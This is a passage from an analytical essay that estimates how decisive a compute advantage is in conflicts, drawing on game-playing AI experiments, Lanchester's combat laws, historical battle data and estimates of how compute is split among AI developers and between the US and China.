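Their explanation starts from how often each position occurs. In AlphaZero's games, position frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Networks learn the common positions best. In Connect Four and Pentago these are openings, because games diverge as they go on. But in Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces from the board, so many different games reach the same few endings, making those common too.

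Large Oware networks have enough capacity to learn endings as well as openings, but they got better at endings and worse at openings, which matter more. In the largest network, errors on early positions fell during training and then rose again, as if it had forgotten them. The improvement at endings was nearly worthless, because even a simple search can solve positions with so few possible moves. Learning endings does not fully explain the decline at openings, since removing late positions from the training data did not fix it.

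A party with more compute can train models of several sizes and keep the best, even if it isn't the largest, so the extra compute should not make the party weaker. But the extra compute may help very little, leaving r close to zero, until the party finds a better training method.

### Two players who never meet

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) gives r for two single-player video games, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival and exploration game Craftax. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues gave every agent they trained the same 1,024 levels. To produce Elo ratings, they counted the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner.

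Increasing training compute tenfold added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which gives r values of 0.60 and 0.56. These are close to the values for Connect Four and Pentago, even though agents in Starpilot and Craftax could not hinder each other. The design is more like two laboratories racing to solve the same problem than like a fight.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues, which the earlier studies did not do for compute. They fitted the trend to runs of up to 10^17 operations and used it to predict the results of larger runs. The prediction held up well at 10^18 operations, but at 10^19 the agents fell about 80 points short in both games. From 10^18 to 10^19 operations, with model sizes chosen according to the trend, ratings rose by about 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, so r was closer to 0.5 in Starpilot and 0.3 in Craftax over that range.

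Craftax also had a stretch where a smaller model beat a larger one with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were giving up fighting for a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. Replacing a skill needs less capacity than adding one, so the smaller model's size was no disadvantage, and it could practise more with the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

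### Chess and Go programs

Chess has the longest record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when the power used grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Both imply r of about 0.6. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had used a similar rule of 200 points to plan their hardware.

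Some of the improvement in these trends probably came from better software rather than compute, because the programs with the most compute were usually also the newest. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 could have matched Kasparov. A fairer test of compute gives the same program different amounts of computing time.

Andreas Strangmüller ran such a test in 2016 with the chess program Komodo, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* records the results. He played matches of 3,000 games between two copies of the program, giving one copy twice as much time as the other. With 20 seconds per game against 10, plus a small allowance for each move, the copy with more time had an advantage of 144 Elo points. The advantage shrank with every further doubling, to 51 points at about 43 minutes against 21. Over the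 same range, r fell from 1.2 to 0.42, although the program and the rules stayed the same.

Much of this decline comes from draws, which rose from 49 to 77 percent of games. In the slowest match, the copy with more time won 19 percent of games and lost 4 percent. Among games that had a winner, it won 81 percent of the slow ones and 89 percent of the fast ones, which puts r at about 2.1 and 2.9 respectively. The right figure for a conflict depends on what happens after a stalemate. If both sides survive and keep what they have, counting a stalemate as half a win is reasonable. If they fight again on the same terms until one of them loses, the larger side's advantage is much greater than the Elo ratings suggest.

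The table converts the measurements into chances of winning, counting a draw as half a win. The Komodo figures for larger ratios are extrapolated from the effect of one doubling, on the assumption that each further doubling has the same effect.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | r | 60 against 40 | 90 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 62% | 94% |
| Komodo chess, fastest games | about 480 | 1.20 | 62% | 93% |
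| Go programs over time | 246 | 0.62 | 56% | 79% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.61 | 56% | 79% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 56% | 79% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 56% | 77% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 56% | 77% |
| Komodo chess, slowest games | about 170 | 0.42 | 54% | 72% |
| Oware | 148 | 0.37 | 54% | 69% |

Most of the values are below 1, so the larger side's win rate was usually lower than its share of compute. In the 60–40 column, the larger side has only a slight advantage at any of the measured values, but in a 90–10 contest the weaker side's chance of winning ranges from 6 to 31 percent.

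### The length of a task as an opponent

The best-attempt model has also appeared outside games. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long people take to do various tasks and records which tasks each AI model can complete. AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains this pattern by treating the task as the AI model's opponent.

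A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain an especially hard one. In Hilton's version, the task gets a number of random difficulty draws proportional to its length, and the AI model gets a number of draws that depends on its ability. The AI model succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest. The odds of success should halve each time the task doubles in length, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Using METR's data, Hilton found exponents between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o1. Most were slightly below 1, as he would expect if the measured task lengths were imprecise.

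Toby Ord had earlier proposed that a long task is a series of short ones, each with the same chance of failure. Ord replied to Hilton that it would be more natural for an AI model to face the parts of a task one at a time and have to pass them all. Hilton accepts that AI models sometimes fail on parts that are not the hardest, and thinks the ideal account would combine the two ideas. Hilton's result makes an exponent near 1 seem less peculiar to Hex. But it relates success to task length, and does not show how much compute an AI model needs to handle a task twice as long.

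### Contests between language models

Current AI agents are mostly language models, and several recent studies have set them against one another. These agents are closer to the systems that might take part in a real conflict, but the studies do not give a value for r because they compare finished products from different companies. The products differ in training data and methods as well as compute, and companies seldom publish how much compute they used.

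*Game Arena* (2026) covers ten of the strongest models available in February 2026. In chess, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rating of 1325, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 1297. The 28-point lead gives the more expensive model a 54 percent chance of winning. Weaker models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, fell further behind as games went on and made more illegal moves. The models therefore differ partly in whether they can keep functioning over a long game, which matters less for a dedicated chess program.

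Strength in one game may also be a poor guide to strength in another. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), researchers matched twelve models on 50 games and estimated how many chips each would win or lose per game. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but its estimates among the simpler games ranged from +1.95 chips in one to −0.50 in another, where it was below every other model with a reported estimate. Some of this variation is noise, because the newest models had faced only one to three opponents in each game. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked last overall, lost 2.29 chips per game in one case and only 0.10 in another. A single number for playing strength could therefore be misleading if a party can choose the kind of contest.

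In *CodeClash* (2025), eight language models competed through programs they wrote. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each of six arenas, and the model that won more rounds won the tournament. Counting tournaments instead of rounds makes an advantage look more decisive. If a model has a 60 percent chance of winning each round and the rounds are independent, it wins 79 percent of tournaments. Any estimate of r therefore needs a definition of what counts as one contest, and "the conflict" between two AI systems might mean a single intrusion or a campaign of several years.

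### From games to open conflict

Nobody has measured r for open conflict between AI systems. The results from games could mislead for several reasons, starting with the ratings themselves.

Like the axioms behind the ratio form, Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely, as Jones notes, and weak Go programs have beaten much stronger ones by exploiting particular flaws. The rule works quite well between copies of one chess program. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, copies of Stockfish 9 played each other with different amounts of thinking time. Three successive doublings of thinking time added 109, 94 and 83 Elo points. Together, these gains predict that a copy with eight times its opponent's thinking time should score 84 percent, and it scored 82 percent.

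An agent's rating also depends on its opponents. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged agents shifted considerably when the researchers altered the group of opponents. Neumann and Gros checked for this problem in Connect Four by recalculating ratings from games against specially built opponents, and the effect of network size on ratings hardly changed.

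The 2026 work on policy optimization also shows how much a better method can help. A program trained with its new algorithm won every game of 19×19 Go against a version of AlphaZero with the same budget of simulated play. Based on compute alone, each side should have won about half. To win 99 percent of games through compute alone, a side would need roughly 2,000 times its opponent's compute at r = 0.6, or about 40 times at r = 1.25. Most measurements of r exclude such differences in method because both players use the same algorithm. In a conflict between rival developers, those differences could easily outweigh a 60–40 split of compute, and perhaps even a 90–10 split.

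These experiments also used little compute. The largest runs by Zheng and colleagues used 10^19 operations, and developers train leading language models with at least a million times as many. The trend was already inaccurate at ten times the compute range it had predicted well, so it is weak evidence about systems so much larger.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on how close the two sides are to the limit of useful skill. In Hex, extra compute stops helping once both sides play perfectly. It can also stop helping against a much weaker opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of chess programs, which may keep improving with exponentially more compute but can already beat any human. A person loses to Stockfish whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre. Hacking may have similar limits if careful defenders can close every flaw in a small system, but perfect play is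 harder to imagine in politics or war.

Finally, games begin from equal positions and have rules that neither player can change. Jones made each agent play both colours equally often, so moving first gave nobody an overall advantage. A chess program cannot attack before the game starts, hide a spare king, refuse to play, or seize its opponent's processors. In an open conflict, a side that captured or destroyed some of its rival's compute would increase its lead for the next encounter, making an early advantage more decisive than in these games. An early advantage would be less decisive if the weaker side could hide.

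## Does the larger force win human battles and wars?

There are no recorded wars between AI systems, so the nearest evidence about open conflict comes from human battles. Historians have recorded army sizes and outcomes for hundreds of battles, which allows rough estimates of the decisiveness parameter r. In one set of European battles, mostly from the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, r is about 0.7. At that value, an army with 60 percent of the soldiers wins 57 percent of the time, and one with 90 percent wins 82 percent. An estimate for the Second World War is much higher, at about 3.4, but it is based on combat power instead of numbers of soldiers.

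### Lanchester's square law and linear law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed two sets of equations during the First World War for how quickly fighting armies lose soldiers. The first set applies when every fighter can aim at any enemy. Suppose one side has x fighters who each disable a enemies per minute, and the other has y fighters who each disable b. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

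dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dx/dy = b·y / (a·x), or a·x·dx = b·y·dy. Adding up these small changes over the whole fight shows that the quantity

a·x² − b·y²

never changes. If it is positive at the start, it is still positive at the end, so the side with x fighters cannot be the one that runs out. This is the square law: a side's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number.

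If 1,000 fighters face 800 equally effective ones, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 360,000, which is the square of 600. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side has 600 fighters, so it has lost 400 and disabled 800. The larger side's advantage grows as the fight goes on. If each fighter disables one enemy every 100 minutes, the larger side loses 8 fighters in the first minute and the smaller side loses 10. The ratio between them rises from 1.25 to almost 1.26, and it keeps rising.

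Lanchester's other equations apply when fighters cannot see their targets and fire into an area, as when an army fights guerrillas. A shot is more likely to hit someone if the area contains more people, so each side's losses also depend on its own numbers:

dx/dt = −b·x·y and dy/dt = −a·x·y.

Dividing now gives dx/dy = b/a, so a·x − b·y stays constant. Under this linear law, strength is proportional to numbers, and 1,000 fighters against 800 leaves only 200 survivors. The same law describes a series of one-to-one duels, in which extra fighters have to wait their turn. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* links the square law to machine guns and artillery. Before those weapons, a force twice as large was twice as powerful, and afterwards it was four times as powerful.

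| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors on the larger side, 1,000 against 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Effectiveness per fighter that the smaller side needs to draw level at 60–40 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| The same at 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| The same at 90–10 | 81 times | 9 times |

Real fights may mix the two. Hwang describes a formula in which the exponent on numbers can take values between 1 and 2. It comes from the biologists Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, who studied fights among social animals. With an exponent of 1.5, a side outnumbered two to one needs fighters about 2.8 times as effective as its opponent's to be evenly matched.

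Lanchester's exponent, which is easy to confuse with r, sets how much quality a side needs to make up for having fewer fighters. By contrast, r sets how likely the stronger side is to win. Both of Lanchester's laws leave out chance, so the stronger side always wins, however small its lead, as it would with an extremely large r. Like the ratio form, both laws give the same result when the two sides grow in proportion. Under the square law, 10,000 fighters against 8,000 finish with 6,000 survivors, the same fraction as before.

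### Many weak copies against a few strong ones

A party with a fixed amount of compute can run many copies of a small AI model or fewer copies of a larger one. If the larger model needs twice as much compute per copy, the party can run only half as many. The larger model is then the better choice only if each copy is more than four times as effective under the square law, or more than twice as effective under the linear law.

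In Jones's Hex experiments, doubling the compute a player used on each move roughly doubled its odds of beating an otherwise identical player. If effectiveness in a conflict rose at the same rate, many weaker copies would be about as good as fewer stronger ones under the linear law, and clearly better under the square law.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to military robots. One of the four competitions it examines is quantity against quality, and it recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass, as well as deception and other strengths. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the calculation behind the case for mass. In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet fighter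 was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. By the same rule, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 advanced jets that are each nine times as lethal.

Cheap robots could also make the larger force the less expensive one. According to ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the 300 jets each cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about two thirds as much as the jets, so the side with the drones would win with roughly 40 percent of the two sides' combined spending.

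This result depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the 300 jets have the strength of 2,700 drones, and they destroy all 950 drones while losing about a third of the jets. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from various air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow a square law. They also found a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence, which they think military theorists have overlooked because they emphasise mass and attacking. These findings weaken the case for using the square law to compare aircraft, as the RAND example does.

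The RAND paper also suggests that a nine-to-one advantage is about the most any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. There is less reason to expect such a limit between AI systems. An 800-point Elo lead means odds of 100 to 1, and leads that large are common between game-playing programs. If those odds measured effectiveness in a fight, the weaker system would need ten times as many copies to match the stronger one under the square law, and a hundred times as many under the linear law.

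Whether AI copies can concentrate their effort depends on the task. If a thousand copies attack one server together, and its few defenders can respond to only some of them, the attack resembles concentrated fire. If the copies have to search for hidden opponents, or each must break into a separate system with its own defender, the linear law fits better.

Hiding could reduce the advantage of larger numbers. RAND researchers expect armies to use AI to coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites, according to ScienceBlog. An opponent with far more computing power might still fail to find the real forces, because processing cannot supply missing information. Gathering forces in one place also makes them easier to hit. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing deadly for the forces that do it,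 though he thinks drone swarms could help attackers again if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

Lanchester's equations leave out two things that matter for software. A party may be able to restore a disabled copy from a backup in minutes, in which case the fight continues until one side loses its hardware or backups. Identical copies also share the same flaws, so one successful attack could disable a thousand at once.

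### How much luck battles contain

Lanchester's law has had some success in describing losses. Hwang cites two studies, by Engel in 1954 and Samz in 1972, which found that it fitted combat data from the battle of Iwo Jima. But we can't infer how often larger armies win from a good fit to the casualties in one battle. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, argues that models of combat rest on a "base of sand" because so little is known empirically about the structure of real combat.

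A version of the equations that includes chance gives a clearer test. If the linear law holds and all fighters are equally effective, each casualty is equally likely to come from either side, and the fight goes on until one side has nobody left. Three fighters beat two 69 percent of the time. With 60 against 40, the larger side wins about 98 percent of the time, because luck mostly evens out over so many casualties. An army of 21,000 would almost never lose to one of 20,000.

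Real armies of that size often lose to slightly smaller ones. The luck in real battles must therefore affect many soldiers at once, as a commander's mistake, a surprise attack or bad ground does. This luck does not cancel out as armies grow. It also would not cancel out among thousands of AI copies that follow the same plan or share a mistaken assumption, so a side with far more compute could still lose.

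### Estimates from European battles and the Second World War

Hwang fitted the ratio form, the difference form and his own combined formula to 315 battles from a 1908 catalogue by Gaston Bodart. He calls them seventeenth-century battles, although the largest group, 108 battles, comes from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers and averaged about 21,000. The data include each battle's winner and loser and the number of soldiers on each side.

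Every battle has one winner and one loser, so Hwang used a simulated coin toss to decide which side's result to enter. He also allowed for the possibility that some armies fought better than others of the same size and that results differed between wars. The ratio form then gave r = 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.94. When he instead entered every battle from both sides and corrected for the duplication, r was 0.80.

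Because army sizes vary widely, the ratio form can be compared with the difference form. The larger army has 5,000 more soldiers both in a battle of 6,000 against 1,000 and in one of 105,000 against 100,000. With Hwang's fitted values, the difference form gives the larger army a 52 percent chance of winning either battle. The ratio form gives it a 78 percent chance in the first and 51 percent in the second.

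The ratio form fits the records better. At the best-fitting values, it makes the recorded outcomes about 300,000 times as probable as the difference form does. It predicts the winner only slightly more often, in 213 of the 315 battles compared with 206 for the difference form, because both formulas give the two sides nearly even chances in many battles.

Hwang's combined formula supports the same conclusion. Its parameter ρ is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and he estimated it at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. The estimate is less than one standard error from 1 and more than five from 0. When he left out armies of more than 100,000, which removed only seven battles, ρ fell to almost exactly 1.

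For the Second World War, Hwang used data compiled by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel whose organisation built a large database of battles since 1600. The data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, a score that Dupuy calculated from troop numbers, weapons and conditions such as terrain. Hwang could not test the difference form because it requires each side's combat power separately. The ratio form gave r = 3.42 and predicted the winner correctly 84 percent of the time.

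| Battles | What the ratio compares | r | 60 against 40 | 90 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, entered from one side | Soldiers | 0.70 | 57% | 82% |
| European, entered from both sides | Soldiers | 0.80 | 58% | 85% |
| Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 | 80% | over 99.9% |

Hwang's Second World War estimate uses 188 observations. These are probably 94 battles, each entered twice, once from each side, since the largest ratio, 7.54, is exactly the reciprocal of the smallest. If Hwang treated the observations as independent, the true margin of error is about 40 percent wider than he reports, though r would still be clearly above 1.

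The fivefold difference in r between the two periods doesn't show that numbers became five times as decisive, because the two estimates measure force differently. A count of soldiers leaves out weapons, training and position. When those factors vary from battle to battle, they act like luck and lower r. A combat-power score includes some of them, so it should predict outcomes better even if war has not changed. Similarly, for AI systems, r could be below 1 for raw compute and well above 1 for a good measure of capability.

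### Leadership, tactics and surprise

Dupuy thought numbers were only part of the explanation. He compared 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. He also stressed morale and leadership.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002) used Dupuy's database to estimate how much each factor changes an attacker's chance of winning. Jia and Skaperdas report their results:

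| Advantage for the attacker | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Force ratio higher by 1 | +5 percentage points |
| Surprise | +14 |
| Logistics | +20 |
| Intelligence | +26 |
| Morale | +27 |
| Leadership | +45 |

Rotte and Schmidt could not distinguish the effects of technology, training and defensive posture from zero. They still concluded that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout the period. The average attacker had 2.2 times the defender's force, so raising the force ratio by 1 meant increasing the attacker's force by almost half. If the attacker's chance of winning was near 50 percent, an effect of 5 percentage points corresponds to an r of roughly 0.45, in the same range as Hwang's estimate for European battles.

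The figure for leadership is suspect because the historians who rated each army's leadership and morale knew who had won, and may have inferred good leadership from victory. Jia and Skaperdas cite a reply by Reiter and Stam, who used the same database, that if hindsight had badly distorted the ratings, almost every rated quality would correlate strongly with victory, but only a few do. This makes a general bias less likely, but leadership may be the quality that historians find hardest to judge separately from the result.

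The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that modern battles depend mainly on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its resources. Soldiers who spread out and use cover, for instance, give the enemy few chances to concentrate fire. As Hwang summarises the argument, superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant. In Lanchester's terms, good tactics can raise each fighter's effectiveness and turn a square-law fight into one closer to the linear law.

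This argument concerns numbers at a given level of skill, and it may not fully apply to compute. An army cannot easily turn extra soldiers into better tactics, but an AI developer can use extra compute to train a system to plan better. Some of what Biddle counts as force employment would therefore depend on compute.

### From battles to disputes between states

Battles usually last a day or two, while wars last months or years and depend on what whole countries can produce. Political scientists often compare two countries by the capability ratio, which is one country's share of the pair's combined capabilities. The usual version averages each country's share of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. This makes it similar to a share of the world's compute.

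Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score from the same underlying data, and it was an order of magnitude better at predicting outcomes.

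That improvement starts from a very low base, so it doesn't mean that the new score predicts most disputes correctly. But both measures used the same information about the same countries, so much of the capability ratio's failure must come from how it combines that information rather than from a lack of connection between resources and outcomes. A simple average treats a large population and a large army as interchangeable, and a single share doesn't show whether the two sides are small states or great powers. A count of chips could mislead in similar ways if it ignored power supplies, developers' skill, or how much of the hardware could work on one task.

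A side's total capabilities are an even less reliable guide to who wins when that side is a coalition. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises work by Kenkel and Ramsay (2025), who modelled both bargaining before a war and the effort each state puts into fighting it. They fitted the model to records of which disputes escalated and who won. They found that a coalition's power differed from the sum of its members' capabilities, because each member has a reason to let its partners do the fighting, and partners also compete with one another.

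Suppose a party with 60 units of compute faces two allies with 20 each. If each ally holds back a quarter of its compute, hoping the other will make up for it, the party has twice as much as they commit together, instead of one and a half times as much.

Kenkel and Ramsay also estimated how effectively each country turned material resources into military power. Population and economic capacity were the best predictors of this effectiveness, ahead of type of government and geopolitical factors. In their simulations, earlier American involvement in major twentieth-century wars could plausibly have changed the outcomes, even after allowing for allies doing less than their share. So resources can matter a great deal in war, even though the standard capability ratio predicts the outcomes of disputes badly.

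### Why the records could mislead

States and commanders choose which conflicts to fight, and their choices can hide the effect of numbers. If r is 2, doubling either army quadruples its odds of winning. But an army of 10,000 might fight one of 20,000 only when its soldiers are effective enough to make the chances even, and otherwise retreat or give in. Smaller armies would then win half of the recorded battles, and anyone who looked only at numbers of soldiers would estimate r at zero.

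Lawsuits have the same problem. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee review a theory that some cases are more likely to settle than others, so the cases that go to trial are not a random sample. Much evidence confirms this. The theory also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, but the evidence does not support that prediction. Selection affects which conflicts we see, but its effect on win rates is hard to predict.

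There is some direct evidence of selection in conflicts between states. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier analysis with their new score and found that conflict was most likely when the state that benefited less from the existing arrangement was also much stronger. Lopsided pairs in which the stronger state is satisfied would therefore appear less often in the records.

Errors in measuring each side's resources also tend to lower the estimate of r. If the errors in the recorded force ratios vary as much as the true ratios do, the estimate will be roughly half the true value. Early modern army sizes are often uncertain, and even an exact count of soldiers is a poor measure of what an army can do.

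Jia and Skaperdas point out that the course of a battle can affect how much each side commits to it, which can also bias estimates in either direction. A side that is winning easily may send some troops elsewhere, which makes numbers look less important, while a side that expects to lose may withdraw troops, which makes numbers look more important. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to be a bigger problem in small engagements than in large battles. They also recommend estimating r separately for different military eras, because changes in technology may have changed it.

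A weak correlation between resources and victory can therefore mean that r is low, but it can also mean that the records measure resources badly, that they leave out conflicts one side declined to fight, or that they include few unequal contests. At r = 3, a side with 55 percent of the resources would win only 65 percent of its battles, while a side with 90 percent would lose about one in 730. To estimate r well, researchers would need lopsided conflicts that neither side had chosen based on its chances of winning, and history contains few of those.

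## Should one count compute or the capability it buys?

If two rivals use the same methods, counting their compute is enough, because a single exponent can describe the whole relationship between compute and the chance of winning. If their methods differ, capability is the better measure, because better algorithms can substitute for many extra chips. How long the difference lasts depends on how quickly methods leak.

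### From chips to the chance of winning

A party concentrates some of its compute in one project, the project turns that compute into capability, and capability raises the chance of winning. Suppose one side's project uses x units and the other's uses y. If capability grows as compute to the power a, and the odds of winning are the ratio of capabilities to the power b, then the odds are

(x^a / y^a)^b = (x/y)^(ab).

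This is the ratio form with r = ab. If a = 0.3 and b = 2, for example, r is 0.6, about the value found for most of the games. A side with 9 times the compute of its opponent then has 1.9 times the capability and odds of winning of 3.7 to 1, or a 79 percent chance.

The experiments with games measured only the product, ab, which is all we need to get from compute to the chance of winning. Using the product also avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit. If we squared everyone's capability score, a would double, b would halve, and r would stay the same. So we can't predict who will win just from knowing that capability has diminishing returns to compute. We also need to know how much a small edge in capability matters.

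The choice could matter a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that, under one standard scaling law, halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By that law, a model trained with nine times as much compute as its rival would make only about 29 percent fewer errors. But that reduction could more than double the success rate of a cyberattack that takes 300 steps and fails at the first mistake, raising it from 5 to 12 percent if the rival's error rate is 1 percent per step.

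Many capability scores are closer to a logarithmic scale than a linear one. The same paper cites work by Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into one index and found that it rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On such an index, as with Elo, a fixed gap in points represents a fixed ratio of compute, so it makes no sense to call a model "twice as capable" because its score is twice as high.

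### Better algorithms as extra compute

A better algorithm achieves the same result with less compute. If one side's algorithms are m times as efficient as the other's, its x units of compute are equivalent to m·x units of the other side's. Researchers call this adjusted amount effective compute. If the other side has y units, the first side's odds of winning become (m·x/y)^r.

Algorithmic efficiency improves by about a factor of three a year, according to an article by Kyle Dotterrer for the Modern War Institute at West Point. At that rate, a side with 40 percent of the compute could match a side with 60 percent if its algorithms were four and a half months ahead. A side with 10 percent would need to be two years ahead of a rival with 90 percent.

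Dotterrer doubts that anyone can stay that far ahead. Researchers publish their methods, change employers and release models that anyone can download, and he reports that these trail the best closed models by about three months. He concludes that the United States can't rely on breakthroughs for a lasting military advantage. If both sides end up with the same algorithms, the multiplier cancels out and the odds go back to (x/y)^r, so a lead in compute still counts. Dotterrer accepts that compute matters but argues that the American lead in it is less secure than it looks, because export rules have loosened and China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity of the United States. He thinks the winner will be whoever puts new AI into military use fastest.

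A leak can even help the richer side. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites evidence that many algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scales, which amounts to raising the exponent a. If both sides learned a method that raised a from 0.3 to 0.4, and b stayed at 2, r would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. In a 90–10 conflict, the weaker side's chance of winning would then fall from 21 to 15 percent.

A developer that copies a finished model gets its capability without doing most of the training. One way to do this is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If the explanation is right, comparing the two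 sides' training compute understates the weaker side's capability. The weaker side would still need its own compute to run what it had copied.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. The table compares each developer with a world total of about 16 million, the central estimate of operating chips in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For each other developer, the last column gives OpenAI's share of the compute the two companies use in total.

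| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world | OpenAI's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% | 52% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% | 59% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% | 64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% | 74% |

No developer has close to 60 percent of the world's compute. But the split between OpenAI and Anthropic was close to 60–40, and no pair among the five was close to 90–10. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million and may have been ahead of OpenAI.

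The 90–10 case looks more like the split in compute between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Between the two countries, that is a split of about 88 to 12.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone owns about a quarter.

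OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use, so a contract can change their shares. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, now SpaceXAI. Based on figures for the end of 2025, that deal alone would raise Anthropic's compute from 1.9 to 4.7 times SpaceXAI's. Renting also means that in a serious conflict, the owner of the chips might be able to switch off one side.

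### Why a large national lead may be worth only months

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has a fifth of America's compute but is only three to six months behind through 2028. China puts two thirds of its compute into one national project, while American companies divide theirs, so the leading American project is only one and a half to two times as large as China's.

Epoch AI's newer figures give a similar result. A project with two thirds of China's 10 percent would have about 7 percent of the world's compute, against 11 percent for OpenAI. A lead of seven to one between countries would shrink to about three to two between projects.

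We can convert a ratio of compute into a delay. Suppose a follower's effective compute is a factor of R behind the leader's and grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches the leader's present level after

ln R / ln g years.

OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year. If a follower's compute also quadruples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year (g = 12). The follower then needs two months to reach the leader's current level if the lead is 1.5 to 1, eight months if it is 5 to 1, and eleven months if it is 9 to 1. The leader is also growing, so the follower stays that many months behind as long as the ratio holds.

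The formula also helps assess a claim by Anthropic that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If each country's leading project got the same share of its country's compute, an 11-fold lead would be worth 12 months if China's compute kept quadrupling, and 26 months if it stopped growing. So the claim is plausible, but only if American companies don't lose much of the advantage by splitting the compute among themselves.

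China might make up for its lack of compute with more researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help little, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster. It concludes that having two to four times as much talent would barely matter, which may go too far. If the speed of progress were a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same model would imply that four times as many researchers could make progress 1.9 times faster. The project also doubts that China has such an advantage, since the United States recruits from all over the world.

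### Does a poorer developer eventually catch up?

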